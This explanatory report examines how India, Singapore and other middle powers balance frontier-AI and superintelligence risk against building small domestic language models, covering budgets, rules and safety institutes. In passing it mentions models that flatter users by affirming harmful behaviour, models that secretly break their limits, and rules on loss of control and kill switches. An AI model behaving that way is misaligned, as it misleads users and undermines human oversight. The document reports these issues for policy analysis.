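# How countries weigh near-term superintelligence risk against building smaller AI models at home

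## The two aims and how they compete

Nearly all the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, are in the United States and China. Other countries must deal with the effects of what those companies build, and their AI policies have come to have two aims. One is to guard against harm from very capable systems built abroad. The other is to have AI of their own, usually small models that run on modest hardware and are trained or adapted at home for local languages and public services. Both aims need money, engineers and ministers' time, and poorer countries are short of all three.

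The first aim is most demanding when the worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Near-term superintelligence risk is the chance that such systems, or the race to build them, cause large-scale harm within about five years. The definition includes the race because companies and states in a hurry can do damage whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. The term now also has a looser use. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes how President Trump used his September 2026 speech to the United Nations to promote "super intelligence" as a new name for frontier AI. That usage covers systems already on sale and has little to do with the older meaning.

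### Why some people expect it soon

Forecasters define superintelligence differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system roughly as able as the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses a looser definition, a system that could run a major company better than any executive or do better research than the best scientists.

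At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said early versions of true superintelligence were possibly "only a couple of years away". He also said that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them, but added that "of course we could be wrong" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the same summit that AGI might come "maybe within the next five years", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By October he had shortened that to two or three years, according to a newspaper profile cited in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Hassabis was speaking of human-level AI rather than superintelligence, so his forecast and Altman's differ more than the dates suggest. Legg and colleagues are less definite,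 and think AGI may come within reach in a decade or less and that nobody can rule out further acceleration afterwards.

The case for short timelines starts from the rapid growth in computing for AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together, these give a yearly rise in "effective compute" of roughly 11-fold, which they round down to tenfold. Over ten years, that would be a factor of ten billion. They acknowledge that how much the extra computing would improve ability is a separate and much harder question.

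The next step is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the latter as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI reported that its research staff were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August, but that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in. The company also wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement.

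In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the loop beyond AI to technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster. They argue that once AI's cognitive work is similar in size to human research effort, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. They recommend preparing early because parliaments and ministries would not speed up to match. Some decisions, such as agreements to share power, are only feasible before the acceleration begins.

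A finance ministry has some reason to take company leaders' AI forecasts seriously. The leaders have a financial stake in them, but their record is better than their reputation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. If longer forecasts slipped in the same proportion, which Todd's scoring cannot show, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2031.

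Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, is probably the best-informed opponent of planning around such dates. He and Sayash Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, since they apply it even to electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and on its way to superintelligence. A technology changes a society only after someone turns the invention into useful products and people and organisations reorganise around them. With electricity, that took decades.

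In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that the public can learn little from rising benchmark scores about whether an AI agent can do a job in the real world. His research group studies the other things that deployment depends on. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. He also warned that people who expect AI to replace them within a few years stop building skills, and that they will have wasted their best years for learning if AI turns out to amplify human work instead. A state that stopped developing its people's skills for the same reason would run a similar risk. On Narayanan's view, a government that trains engineers and gets useful tools into clinics and schools is already doing much of what preparation requires.

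Narayanan claims that his framework holds unless some break, such as self-improvement, makes future impacts unlike past ones. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits what he calls the superintelligence perspective into separate claims that self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation of the world are imminent. Narayanan's argument bears mostly on the claim about transformation. It is weaker against security risks, because a small group could use a powerful model to attack a power grid before the rest of the economy adopts it.

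### Size, open weights and memory

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's servers, and users send it questions over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model's owner can raise its price, change its behaviour or withdraw it from a country overnight. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to a copy already on a ministry's own machines. For the same reason, nobody can recall an open-weight model that proves dangerous.

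A model's weights are useful only with hardware that has enough memory to hold them. The memory needed, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers commonly store weights at 16 bits and can round them to 8 or 4, which usually reduces quality somewhat.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
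| 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion needs about 500 GB, or at least seven data-centre chips with 80 GB each, plus extra memory for long conversations. Many large models save computation by using only a fraction of their parameters for each word, but all of them normally have to stay in memory. A district hospital can own a machine that runs the smaller model, while the larger one needs a data centre with its own power supply and staff.

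A country can get its own model by training one from scratch, starting with random numbers and a vast body of text, or by taking an existing open-weight model and continuing its training on, say, Swahili newspapers or court records. Computation rises in proportion to parameters times text, so adapting a model on 50 billion fragments of words takes about one two-hundredth of the computation needed to train it on 10 trillion. Adapting can also take less memory. A standard training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 GB for a model with 10 billion parameters, whereas methods that freeze the original weights and train a small add-on can fit on one good graphics card. But the country has less knowledge of an adapted model and less control over it, because the model inherits the original's gaps, habits and possible hidden flaws, and its new owners seldom know what text the original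 was trained on.

AI abilities keep getting cheaper, so size is not a fixed barrier. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. A country willing to wait could therefore have today's frontier abilities for very little money. They make an exception for conflict. In cyber-defence, both sides spend more as prices fall, and a defender using last year's model may face an attacker using this year's.

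### Sovereign AI, and two disputed labels

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, define sovereign AI as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. They find four motives behind it: security, economic gain, models that reflect local language and law, and influence over international rules. They judge that almost no country can control the full chain, from minerals and chips to applications, and warn that national projects can end up as stranded or underused investments.

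The Global South loosely means the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. People dispute whether it includes China, which claims a place in it, or the rich Gulf states, and whether a label that covers both India and Chad is useful. Scholars also disagree about what makes a country a "middle power". Some go by its resources, others by its conduct, such as a habit of building coalitions. For AI policy, a workable definition is a country with real economic and institutional weight that does not build frontier models. The boundary is still unclear. Tanner and colleagues rank the European Union as a bloc beside the United States and China, but group Germany, taken individually, with countries that are strong only in particular layers of the technology. India fits the definitions of both the Global South and a middle power, though many analysts would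 rank it above the middle powers.

### Where the aims collide, and where they help each other

Money and skilled staff are the plainest point of conflict. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a planning problem in which a government divides a budget $B$ among data, computing power, models and norms, by which they mean local languages, values and priorities:

$$x_D + x_C + x_M + x_N \le B$$

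Spending on each item has diminishing returns. Spending $x_N$ on norms, for instance, yields a capacity of $1 - e^{-a_N x_N}$, where $a_N$ measures how well the country turns money into results. The planner does best when the last rupee spent on each item brings the same gain.

Adding protection against frontier AI to the four items takes one more term. Let $x_R$ be spending on testing, forecasting and emergency plans, $w_R$ the weight the government gives to the risk, and $a_R$ its skill at reducing it. The value of the first rupee spent on protection is then proportional to $w_R a_R$, and a rational planner spends it only if the other items offer less. On a fixed budget, an ambitious model programme raises the return that protection must beat and can push $x_R$ to zero. But $x_R$ is also zero if $w_R$ is zero, however large the budget, and in that case none of the money freed by cancelling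 the domestic model would go to protection. A government that is short of money and one that ignores the risk would therefore have identical accounts until their budgets grew, when only the first might start spending on protection.

In some capitals, political attention is scarcer than money and harder to measure. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the New Delhi meeting a decisive shift away from theoretical hazards and toward spreading AI's benefits. The agenda is fairly good evidence of what leaders wanted to discuss, but it reveals little about what their security services were doing. Safety concerns can also crowd out other priorities. Sinha complains that they "completely hijacked" public debate in September 2026, and argues that talk of both rogue minds and utopias misdirects public concern and derails law-making.

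A country's AI ambitions can discourage it from seeking limits on AI, but they can also strengthen its bargaining position. At the New Delhi summit, Google announced an AI hub as part of a 15-billion-dollar investment in India, and the Tata group announced a data centre in partnership with OpenAI. A government that wants such deals has a reason not to press the same firms for limits or back the 2026 calls to slow development. A government that relies on open weights for its domestic model has a reason to oppose restrictions on releasing them, even where those restrictions would reduce a real danger. But a country with no AI of its own has little bargaining power. Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance, told the summit that "India cannot afford to rent intelligence", and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral wanted everyone who runs AI to hold "the on and off button".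 Even a mediocre domestic model makes a country less vulnerable to being cut off, and may help it get heard when others write the rules.

The two aims can also draw on the same people and equipment. Engineers who have trained a small model know how models fail, and can staff an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises government on their risks. A public computing cluster can run safety tests at night. Speakers of Hausa or Tamil can find dangerous answers that a tester who speaks only English would miss. But building small models does not automatically improve oversight. Singh and Sengupta observe that India, which has put small models near the centre of its programme, still lacks a coordinated way to govern how models change after release. Testing frontier agents also requires a lot of computing, and access that only the developer can grant. By mid-August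 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than 600 dollars' worth of AI a day. An outside tester who used as much for 250 days a year would spend more than 150,000 dollars, not counting salary.

So a country that builds small models and does little about frontier risk has not necessarily traded one for the other, since poverty or sincere agreement with Narayanan could explain both. If choosing small models causes the neglect, safety teams should lose staff or money as domestic programmes grow, and countries without such programmes should be better prepared than similar countries that have them. If the two only occur together, countries that build nothing should be just as exposed, and some of the countries keenest to build small models should be among the better prepared.

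## What India's government has written and said

India is the best-documented case of a government that prefers small models. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, chapter 14 of the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey for 2025-26, gives the fullest statement of its reasons. The Survey is non-binding advice from the ministry's economists, and a different ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs AI policy. The Survey's newest figures date from 31 December 2025, so it predates the New Delhi summit and the alarms of late 2026.

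### The case against chasing the frontier

India's Economic Survey argues that the country lacks the resources to compete in frontier AI. Training a frontier model takes capital, computing power, data and electricity on a scale that only a few firms can afford, and export controls limit who can buy the most advanced chips. The Survey calls the fiscal cost of closing the gap prohibitive and the pursuit of frontier models increasingly unsustainable. It prefers to fund systems built for particular sectors, such as health, farming and public administration.

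They single out water among the physical limits. By their figures, an AI data centre can use up to two million litres a day, and India's groundwater is already under strain. They also cite a July 2024 incident in Northern Virginia, when 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid at once and operators narrowly avoided a blackout.

Part of the argument rests on a prediction about finance. The economists cite projections that some AI firms will burn half a trillion dollars by 2030, warn that losses could spread if the debt behind the boom goes bad, and conclude that a country that starts late can learn from others' mistakes. They may be right about the investors, but a country that wisely stays out of the investment may still have to deal with the effects of the AI that the boom produces.

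The economists simulated Indian data-centre operators over 40 quarters to see whether money alone could solve the problem. Each operator needs finance, a grid connection and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models.

| Scenario | Growth in Indian demand | What else changes | What holds operators back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% a year | India accounts for 4% of world GPU demand, and investors want a 15% return | Finance at first, then GPUs for most of the ten years |
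| High foreign demand | 24% a year | Demand abroad grows almost twice as fast | Finance for much longer, then GPUs |
| Easy money | 32% a year | India accounts for 6% of world GPU demand, and investors accept 10% | Finance for two quarters less than in the baseline, then GPUs, with occasional waits for the grid |

In the simulation, operators queued for chips even when credit was plentiful. The economists call it a stress test rather than a forecast. That is fair, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions that India gets a small share of world supply and that access to chips is partly a matter of chance. The simulation reasonably supports the view that India could not quickly buy its way to the frontier. It has no bearing on whether small models are good enough for the jobs India has in mind.

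The argument is that small models avoid the queue because they can run on phones and personal computers. Running them locally also keeps sensitive data inside the hospital or ministry that owns it. The Economic Survey lists examples of frugal Indian AI, including thermal imaging for breast cancer, landslide alerts in the Himalayas, a farm-trading network that has reached 1.8 million farmers and a pilot in 18 classrooms. But thermal cameras and landslide sensors don't compete with frontier language models, so their success is weak evidence about which language models to build. MeitY's Bhashini programme and AI4Bharat, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, are better examples because they work on language and voice systems that let people use digital services by speaking their own language.

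The economists don't reject large models outright. They say in a footnote that the know-how from India's existing frontier efforts will eventually help those building small models too.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, makes the same case. He has said that small models can serve more than 90% of uses, and on other occasions 95%. If the higher figure is right, it would justify a good deal of spending on small models, since most clerks, farmers and nurses would get what they need from them. But the figure counts uses, and some uses can do more harm than others. Designing pathogens and breaking into power companies' networks make up a tiny share of AI use, but they may require the most capable models. A government therefore can't use the 95% figure to judge how much to worry about the remaining uses.

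### What the economists mean by risk

The economists conclude that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", referring to the risks of dependence rather than AI risk in general. A country that only buys AI is vulnerable when relations with the seller worsen, much as buyers of semiconductors and critical minerals already are. It can't tell when the owner of a closed model changes how the model behaves. It also loses the income from its own data. India in particular also worries that foreign clients may stop hiring Indian IT firms for work that AI can do.

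Domestic models are sensible insurance against all of these risks, but they protect very little against the risk of near-term superintelligence. If a frontier system built in California caused a disaster, a country with 20 small models of its own would be about as exposed as a country with none, except to the extent that its engineers understood the problem sooner. So the economists' ranking may well be right for the risks they had in mind, but it doesn't cover all the risks AI poses to India. The economists also don't want India to cut itself off, because they consider complete self-sufficiency neither feasible nor efficient.

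### Experiment first, bind later

The Economic Survey's roadmap puts "coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last". In the opening phase, India would set up a shared code repository, pool public datasets and computing power, and concentrate on small open-weight models for particular sectors. In the medium term, it would write risk-based obligations into rules, leave enforcement to each sector's existing regulators, and have its AI safety institute move from analysis to structured testing. In the long term, it would seek access to advanced hardware through diplomacy and partnerships.

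The economists would delay most binding rules because audits, transparency reports and liability cover are largely fixed expenses that a rich American firm can absorb but an Indian start-up often can't. But they would use existing data-protection law in the first phase to make large-scale AI training auditable, so "binding last" slightly overstates their plan.

The chapter's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the roadmap. It states that safety "cannot be deferred" and that regulation has to develop alongside deployment, "not in its aftermath". The two are compatible if the roadmap is read as a plan for heavy obligations and the conclusion as a demand for light supervision from the start, but the chapter never makes that distinction. An official could as easily cite the roadmap to postpone safety work as cite the conclusion to begin it.

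The phases have no dates. India moves to the second once coordination works and early experiments have produced evidence. Waiting for evidence suits harms that occur one small case at a time, such as a biased loan decision or a faked video, because regulators can learn from the early cases, but it works much less well for a harm that is very large the first time it happens. The safety institute's structured testing is also planned for the medium term. If Altman's "couple of years" were right, India would be starting to test advanced models at about the time it needed the results. If Narayanan is right that technology spreads slowly, the order is reasonable.

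The economists are willing to slow AI down to protect jobs. They propose an AI Economic Council that would sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", and would require an assessment of the effect on workers before major deployments. The proposal draws on their statistical study of American employment between March 2016 and July 2025, which found that after December 2022 hiring in professional, business and information services responded less to growth in output than before. The rest of the private sector showed no such change. They call this a structural shift and do not go as far as attributing it to AI. The council would have real power over what Indian firms deploy, but its power would not extend to what foreign laboratories build.

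### A safety section without superintelligence

The economists begin their section on safety with "Lastly, and most importantly". The section has nine of the chapter's 101 numbered paragraphs, compared with 20 for their framework on data. Length is a poor measure of importance, though, and the safety section is more specific than much of the rest of the chapter.

One of their concerns is biology. Hobbyists can now buy cheap kits for CRISPR, a method of editing genes. The economists think the kits alone pose little danger, but they worry that a motivated person with no formal training could "in principle" engineer a pathogen by combining them with AI models that can generate genetic sequences and guide an experiment. The Economic Survey cites no test of how much current models help, so this is a concern more than a finding. Still, it is an official warning about mass harm from a government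 that critics sometimes accuse of thinking only about uses such as chatbots for farmers.

They are equally blunt about big technology firms. Relying on AI Lab Watch, an independent group that reviews developers' safety claims, they write that these firms hide the reasoning behind their evaluations, interpret results dubiously and claim safeguards for which the public has no evidence. They want publishing evaluation results to be a non-negotiable condition, but don't explain how India would impose it on a company in San Francisco. Access to the Indian market and to government contracts would give India some leverage.

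The economists also worry about flattery, citing experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which widely used models affirmed users' behaviour too readily, even when it was harmful. Users trusted those models more, which gives commercial developers a reason not to fix the problem.

To address much of this, the economists recommend a larger AI safety institute. It would regularly test models by having staff deliberately try to misuse or break them. It would also set strict limits on uses such as predictive policing and facial recognition, and evaluate high-risk models jointly with its British and American counterparts. The institutes would share computing equipment, which would help with the cost of testing frontier agents. The economists also want protection for whistle-blowers, a recommendation they take from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*.

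The chapter doesn't mention superintelligence, artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI. The economists come closest in a footnote, where they commend the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero, on the need for independent safety bodies. The reference soon leads to warnings about AI escaping human control, which the economists don't repeat.

The Economic Survey comes close to the subject once more, in a passage on work. The economist Pascual Restrepo has described a future in which AI gradually makes human mental labour economically irrelevant. The Survey calls this a "low probability, high-impact event", and its economists consider it more likely that people will direct the machines. They write that AI is "a powerful ship rather than an independent navigator". The comparison is about office work, but anyone who accepts it assumes that AI will not pursue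 a course of its own, which is the point in dispute between people who fear loss of control and people who don't. The economists are also inconsistent about small probabilities. They set Restrepo's scenario aside as unlikely, but called for a bigger institute because somebody might in principle engineer a pathogen.

The chapter's omission of loss of control is modest evidence that the risk carried little weight with one group of officials in late 2025. The chapter does discuss home-made pathogens, so the economists evidently considered catastrophe part of their brief. If they had written only about growth and jobs, the omission would mean almost nothing. Still, states don't normally publish their fears about rogue AI in an economic review, and India's security agencies may hold views that they never print. Official texts can show that someone in government knew of a risk and was willing to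 name it in public, but not that anyone has the job of dealing with it. Budgets, staff and tenders are better evidence of that.

### The IndiaAI Mission and its models

Most of the visible effort goes through the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) puts its budget at ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or somewhat more than $1 billion). The finance ministry's economists expect AI firms to burn some 400 times as much, half a trillion dollars, by 2030. If the mission spent its entire budget on the 20 models it has approved and nothing on chips, skills or start-ups, each model would get around $60 million.

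Twelve start-ups are building those models, which include general-purpose language models and small ones for particular sectors. Sarvam and BharatGen have each released several. Soket has released EKA-1, and ZenteiQ has released Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B. If "5B" means five billion parameters, as it usually does, the larger Dhir model needs about 2.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and would fit on a good phone. Other firms, including Tech Mahindra and Fractal, expect to release theirs over the next 12 to 15 months.

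Six of the mission's seven main components concern computing power, an innovation centre, datasets, applications, skills and finance for start-ups. The seventh is called Safe & Trusted AI, and its projects deal with deepfake detection, privacy, bias and risk assessment, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The first three project areas address harms from everyday use. Risk assessment could cover frontier models, depending on whose models the teams assess. Including safety as a component is weak evidence that the government prioritises it, and the component's budget would be much stronger evidence.

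The government's most concrete commitments are on computing power. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw said that officials put demand at 10,000 GPUs and would begin with a tender for 5,000, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, adds that the government will guarantee use of the chips for up to five years. Suppliers can borrow against such a guarantee, which partly addresses the shortage of finance in the economists' simulation. The guarantee does not ease the world shortage of chips, which was the bigger obstacle in that simulation.

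On 9 November, Business Standard reported that the government was likely to push for Indian AI in state-run critical sectors such as defence and aerospace, citing anonymous senior officials. One said this could include asking critical departments, in Delhi and in the states, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. This plan is under discussion and may never become an order. The government has also asked defence bodies, which are developing models on machines cut off from outside networks, to review how they could use the mission's models.

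The official who defended the idea said that India wants enough capability of its own to use these models in crucial sectors. He or she also said that some of the models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but the report cites no test for that figure. There is a reasonable case for the policy even without the figure, since no foreign company could cut off the defence ministry's access or see the secrets its staff type in.

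Defence against frontier AI is different, because attackers can use the best model available. Indian defenders restricted to domestic models would lose tools that could find weaknesses before attackers do. A ban with an exception for security testing would prevent most of that loss, but the officials' remarks do not make clear whether a ban would include such an exception.

### The safety institute and its advocates

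India's AI governance guidelines, issued by MeitY on 5 November 2025, propose a safety institute, an AI Governance Group and an expert committee on technology and policy. According to IANS, the guidelines rest on principles such as trust and putting people first, and name misinformation, deepfakes, algorithmic bias and unintended harm to society among the main risks. They also call for a review of existing law to find gaps, for instance on liability and copyright.

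It is unclear whether India has an institute able to test a frontier model. The finance ministry's economists still called the institute "proposed" when they recommended enlarging it. Nine months later, on 1 October 2026, the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, which suggests that no well-known institute was operating by then. There may be little-publicized staff and projects. But an institute that other governments are supposed to treat as a partner needs a public record of tests, and judging by this evidence, India's had little.

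The piece warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will inherit their definition. This applies the government's own argument about dependence to safety. If passively consuming other countries' models is dangerous, passively relying on their tests, which foreign staff design and mostly run in English, should be too. Two weeks earlier another opinion article, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), had urged the government to act now and set an example on safety for emerging economies. India could act on both pieces and still build small models, because building its own models doesn't prevent it from testing those of other countries.

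A defender of the policy could reply that India has few means of testing frontier models. A new institute in Delhi would have to wait behind the British and American ones for early access, and it would mostly read company reports until the IndiaAI Mission had trained enough engineers to staff it. I suspect many officials believe roughly this.

This argument supports starting small more than not starting, because no developer will give access to an institute without staff.

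### From no new law to a delayed one

At the end of 2025 the government saw no need for a general AI law. On 19 December it told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and sector regulators were enough for now, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The harms it listed were bias, discrimination, unfair results, exclusion and limited transparency. The finance ministry's economists also preferred existing regulators to a comprehensive law.

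MeitY had begun to reconsider a separate AI law by the summer. S Krishnan, the IT secretary and the ministry's senior civil servant, said on 3 July 2026 that the time for one had probably come (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). Vaishnaw had made a similar point in June. Krishnan's examples were deepfakes and other synthetic content, on which India had already tightened its rules. Since February, platforms have had three hours to take down such content once a court or competent authority flags it. The move toward a law therefore began before the September calls to slow AI development, and over more ordinary concerns such as deepfakes.

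The economists' roadmap advised that binding rules should come last, but within months the government was preparing to consult on a law. The law could still follow the substance of their advice by placing graduated duties on firms and leaving enforcement to sector regulators.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, as the basis for future regulation. He said its most important subject would be safety in the use of AI. The New Indian Express lists the other topics as deepfakes, harm to users, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills and making sure no section of society is left behind. He wanted a "techno-legal" approach, using technical tools as well as statutes, and he gave industry the primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. Giving industry that role fits poorly with the economists' complaint that the biggest firms can't be trusted to report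 on their own safety tests.

Nearly every item on the October list concerns people misusing AI or being harmed by its use. Cybersecurity is the item most likely to involve frontier models, since their hacking capabilities matter to a bank or a power company whether or not India ever licenses the models. Nothing Vaishnaw announced that day committed the paper to covering superintelligence or loss of control.

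On 23 October, Vaishnaw went further and said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He also said that AI must always remain under human control, in a speech covered in Telugu by Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026). The newspaper, not Vaishnaw, linked the remark to worldwide concern about models that secretly break the limits placed on them. His call for human control could mean preventing a runaway system or having a clerk check a computer's decision on a loan.

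EconoTimes reports that the minister urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. India can't set shared principles alone by building small models, so he was at least acknowledging a problem that domestic models don't solve. He didn't explain what had changed the government's mind about a law.

Indian critics disagree about what the law should contain. Pattanaik's September opinion article, *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), argues that the law's content matters more than whether it passes. He wants it to build on India's public digital infrastructure, borrow the European Union's method of matching duties to risk, and hold the state to the same standard as business. The finance ministry's economists would agree on the last point, at least for predictive policing and facial recognition, which they want to restrict in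 both the public and private sectors.

The month ended on 8 November without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to global concern about AI and encryption. The paper's contents are therefore still known only from the minister's promises. The explanation is the clearest sign so far that frontier AI built abroad affects Indian policy, because the ministry would have had no reason to offer it if it thought small models settled the matter. But it could also be an excuse for a late document. The published text should make it easier to tell. If it has provisions on testing foreign frontier models, reporting serious incidents or replacing vulnerable encryption, the ministry probably used the extra weeks to think about them. If it covers only the topics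 of 8 October, the advanced models changed little besides the timetable.

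## What other governments have written and funded

India's government has explained its reasoning at unusual length. Others have mostly announced a model, a budget or a bill without explaining how these fit together. Four questions make them easier to compare: which model the country is building, how much public money supports it, what official texts contain about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and which body is responsible for dealing with that risk. The first two answers are usually in press announcements. The other two are scattered through statutes, guidance notes and unpassed bills, which five researchers spent much of the summer of 2026 reading.

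### The rules of twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies sell and use AI. It uses a Californian law's definition of a frontier model, which is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. According to published estimates, no company based in these jurisdictions, including Mistral in France, had trained such a model by 30 July 2026.

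They chose the sample by hand, aiming for a spread of regions and for languages their team could read. To check its range, they scored each jurisdiction on six measures, including economic weight, computing resources and participation in AI diplomacy. Kenya scored lowest, at 3.42, and France highest, at 8.15. Eight of the twenty are in the Global South, loosely defined: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

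The researchers looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. These include every frontier model and many smaller ones. They coded provisions in four areas: assessing risks to a whole sector or society, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also included documents that never mentioned general-purpose AI if they covered loss of control over an AI system or "uplift", meaning substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a full search in one area found nothing, they recorded that as a finding.

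The final set contains 101 documents and 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the European Union (26) and Brazil (18) have more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies, and apparently the UAE, whose only binding rules cover a financial free zone in Dubai.

Outside the EU, binding rules on general-purpose AI mostly apply to courts, online platforms and other users or distributors, rather than to the companies that build the models. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide duties in force that require developers to assess large-scale risks. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about testing. In the abstract, they name the EU as the only place with a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but in the detailed findings they add Article 30 of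 South Korea's Framework Act. The detailed version is more credible because it cites a specific article. By either count, only one or two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty.

Catastrophic dangers appear less often than everyday ones. Among the provisions on risk assessment, 21 cover cybersecurity and 21 cover fundamental rights, while 11 each cover loss of control and weapons uplift. Of 127 prohibitions, one concerns weapons uplift and none concerns offensive hacking. Governments that write about loss of control describe it so differently that their rules would be hard to combine. Emirati ethics principles forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch.

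Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Of the eight Global South jurisdictions, only India has such a body. India's institute could qualify despite its thin public record of tests because the count is based on mandates rather than staff or budgets.

The study is a working paper. Its framework comes partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU does well in it. A language model helped extract and code many of the provisions, though a researcher checked each one against the original. Schwab and colleagues deliberately left out computing power, skills and local-language models, which they suspect many governments find "the more pressing half of the question", so those topics have to be examined country by country.

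### Singapore and its neighbours

Singapore's government-backed AI programme, AI Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. In December 2023 the government announced 70 million Singapore dollars (a little over 50 million US dollars) for a national language-model programme that includes this work. AI Singapore has built some later versions by adapting open-weight models from Google and Alibaba.

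*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) treats SEA-LION as an attempt to keep authority over language and culture in the region. SEA-LION has won praise for handling Indonesian languages better than the leading corporate models. Two Indonesian companies, Indosat and GoTo, built their own Sahabat-AI models from it in 2024, so Indonesia got a local model largely through private firms and a neighbour's public spending.

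Singapore has published more on frontier risk than most other countries that build small models. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions in 13 Singaporean documents. Singapore's voluntary AI Verify testing framework contains the only provision outside the EU for assessing weapons uplift before a model's release. The government also promised in its 2023 national strategy to test frontier models itself. Singapore has an AI safety institute, but the institute has no enforcement powers. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, credits the country with introducing the Singapore Consensus on AI safety.

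None of this obliges a developer to do anything. Singapore has only six million people, too small a market to give it much leverage over OpenAI, so voluntary tools and diplomacy may be the best it can manage. But it shows that a government can fund small models and take an interest in frontier testing at the same time. Singapore is also one of the richest countries in the world, so its example is of little use in judging what Indonesia or Kenya could afford.

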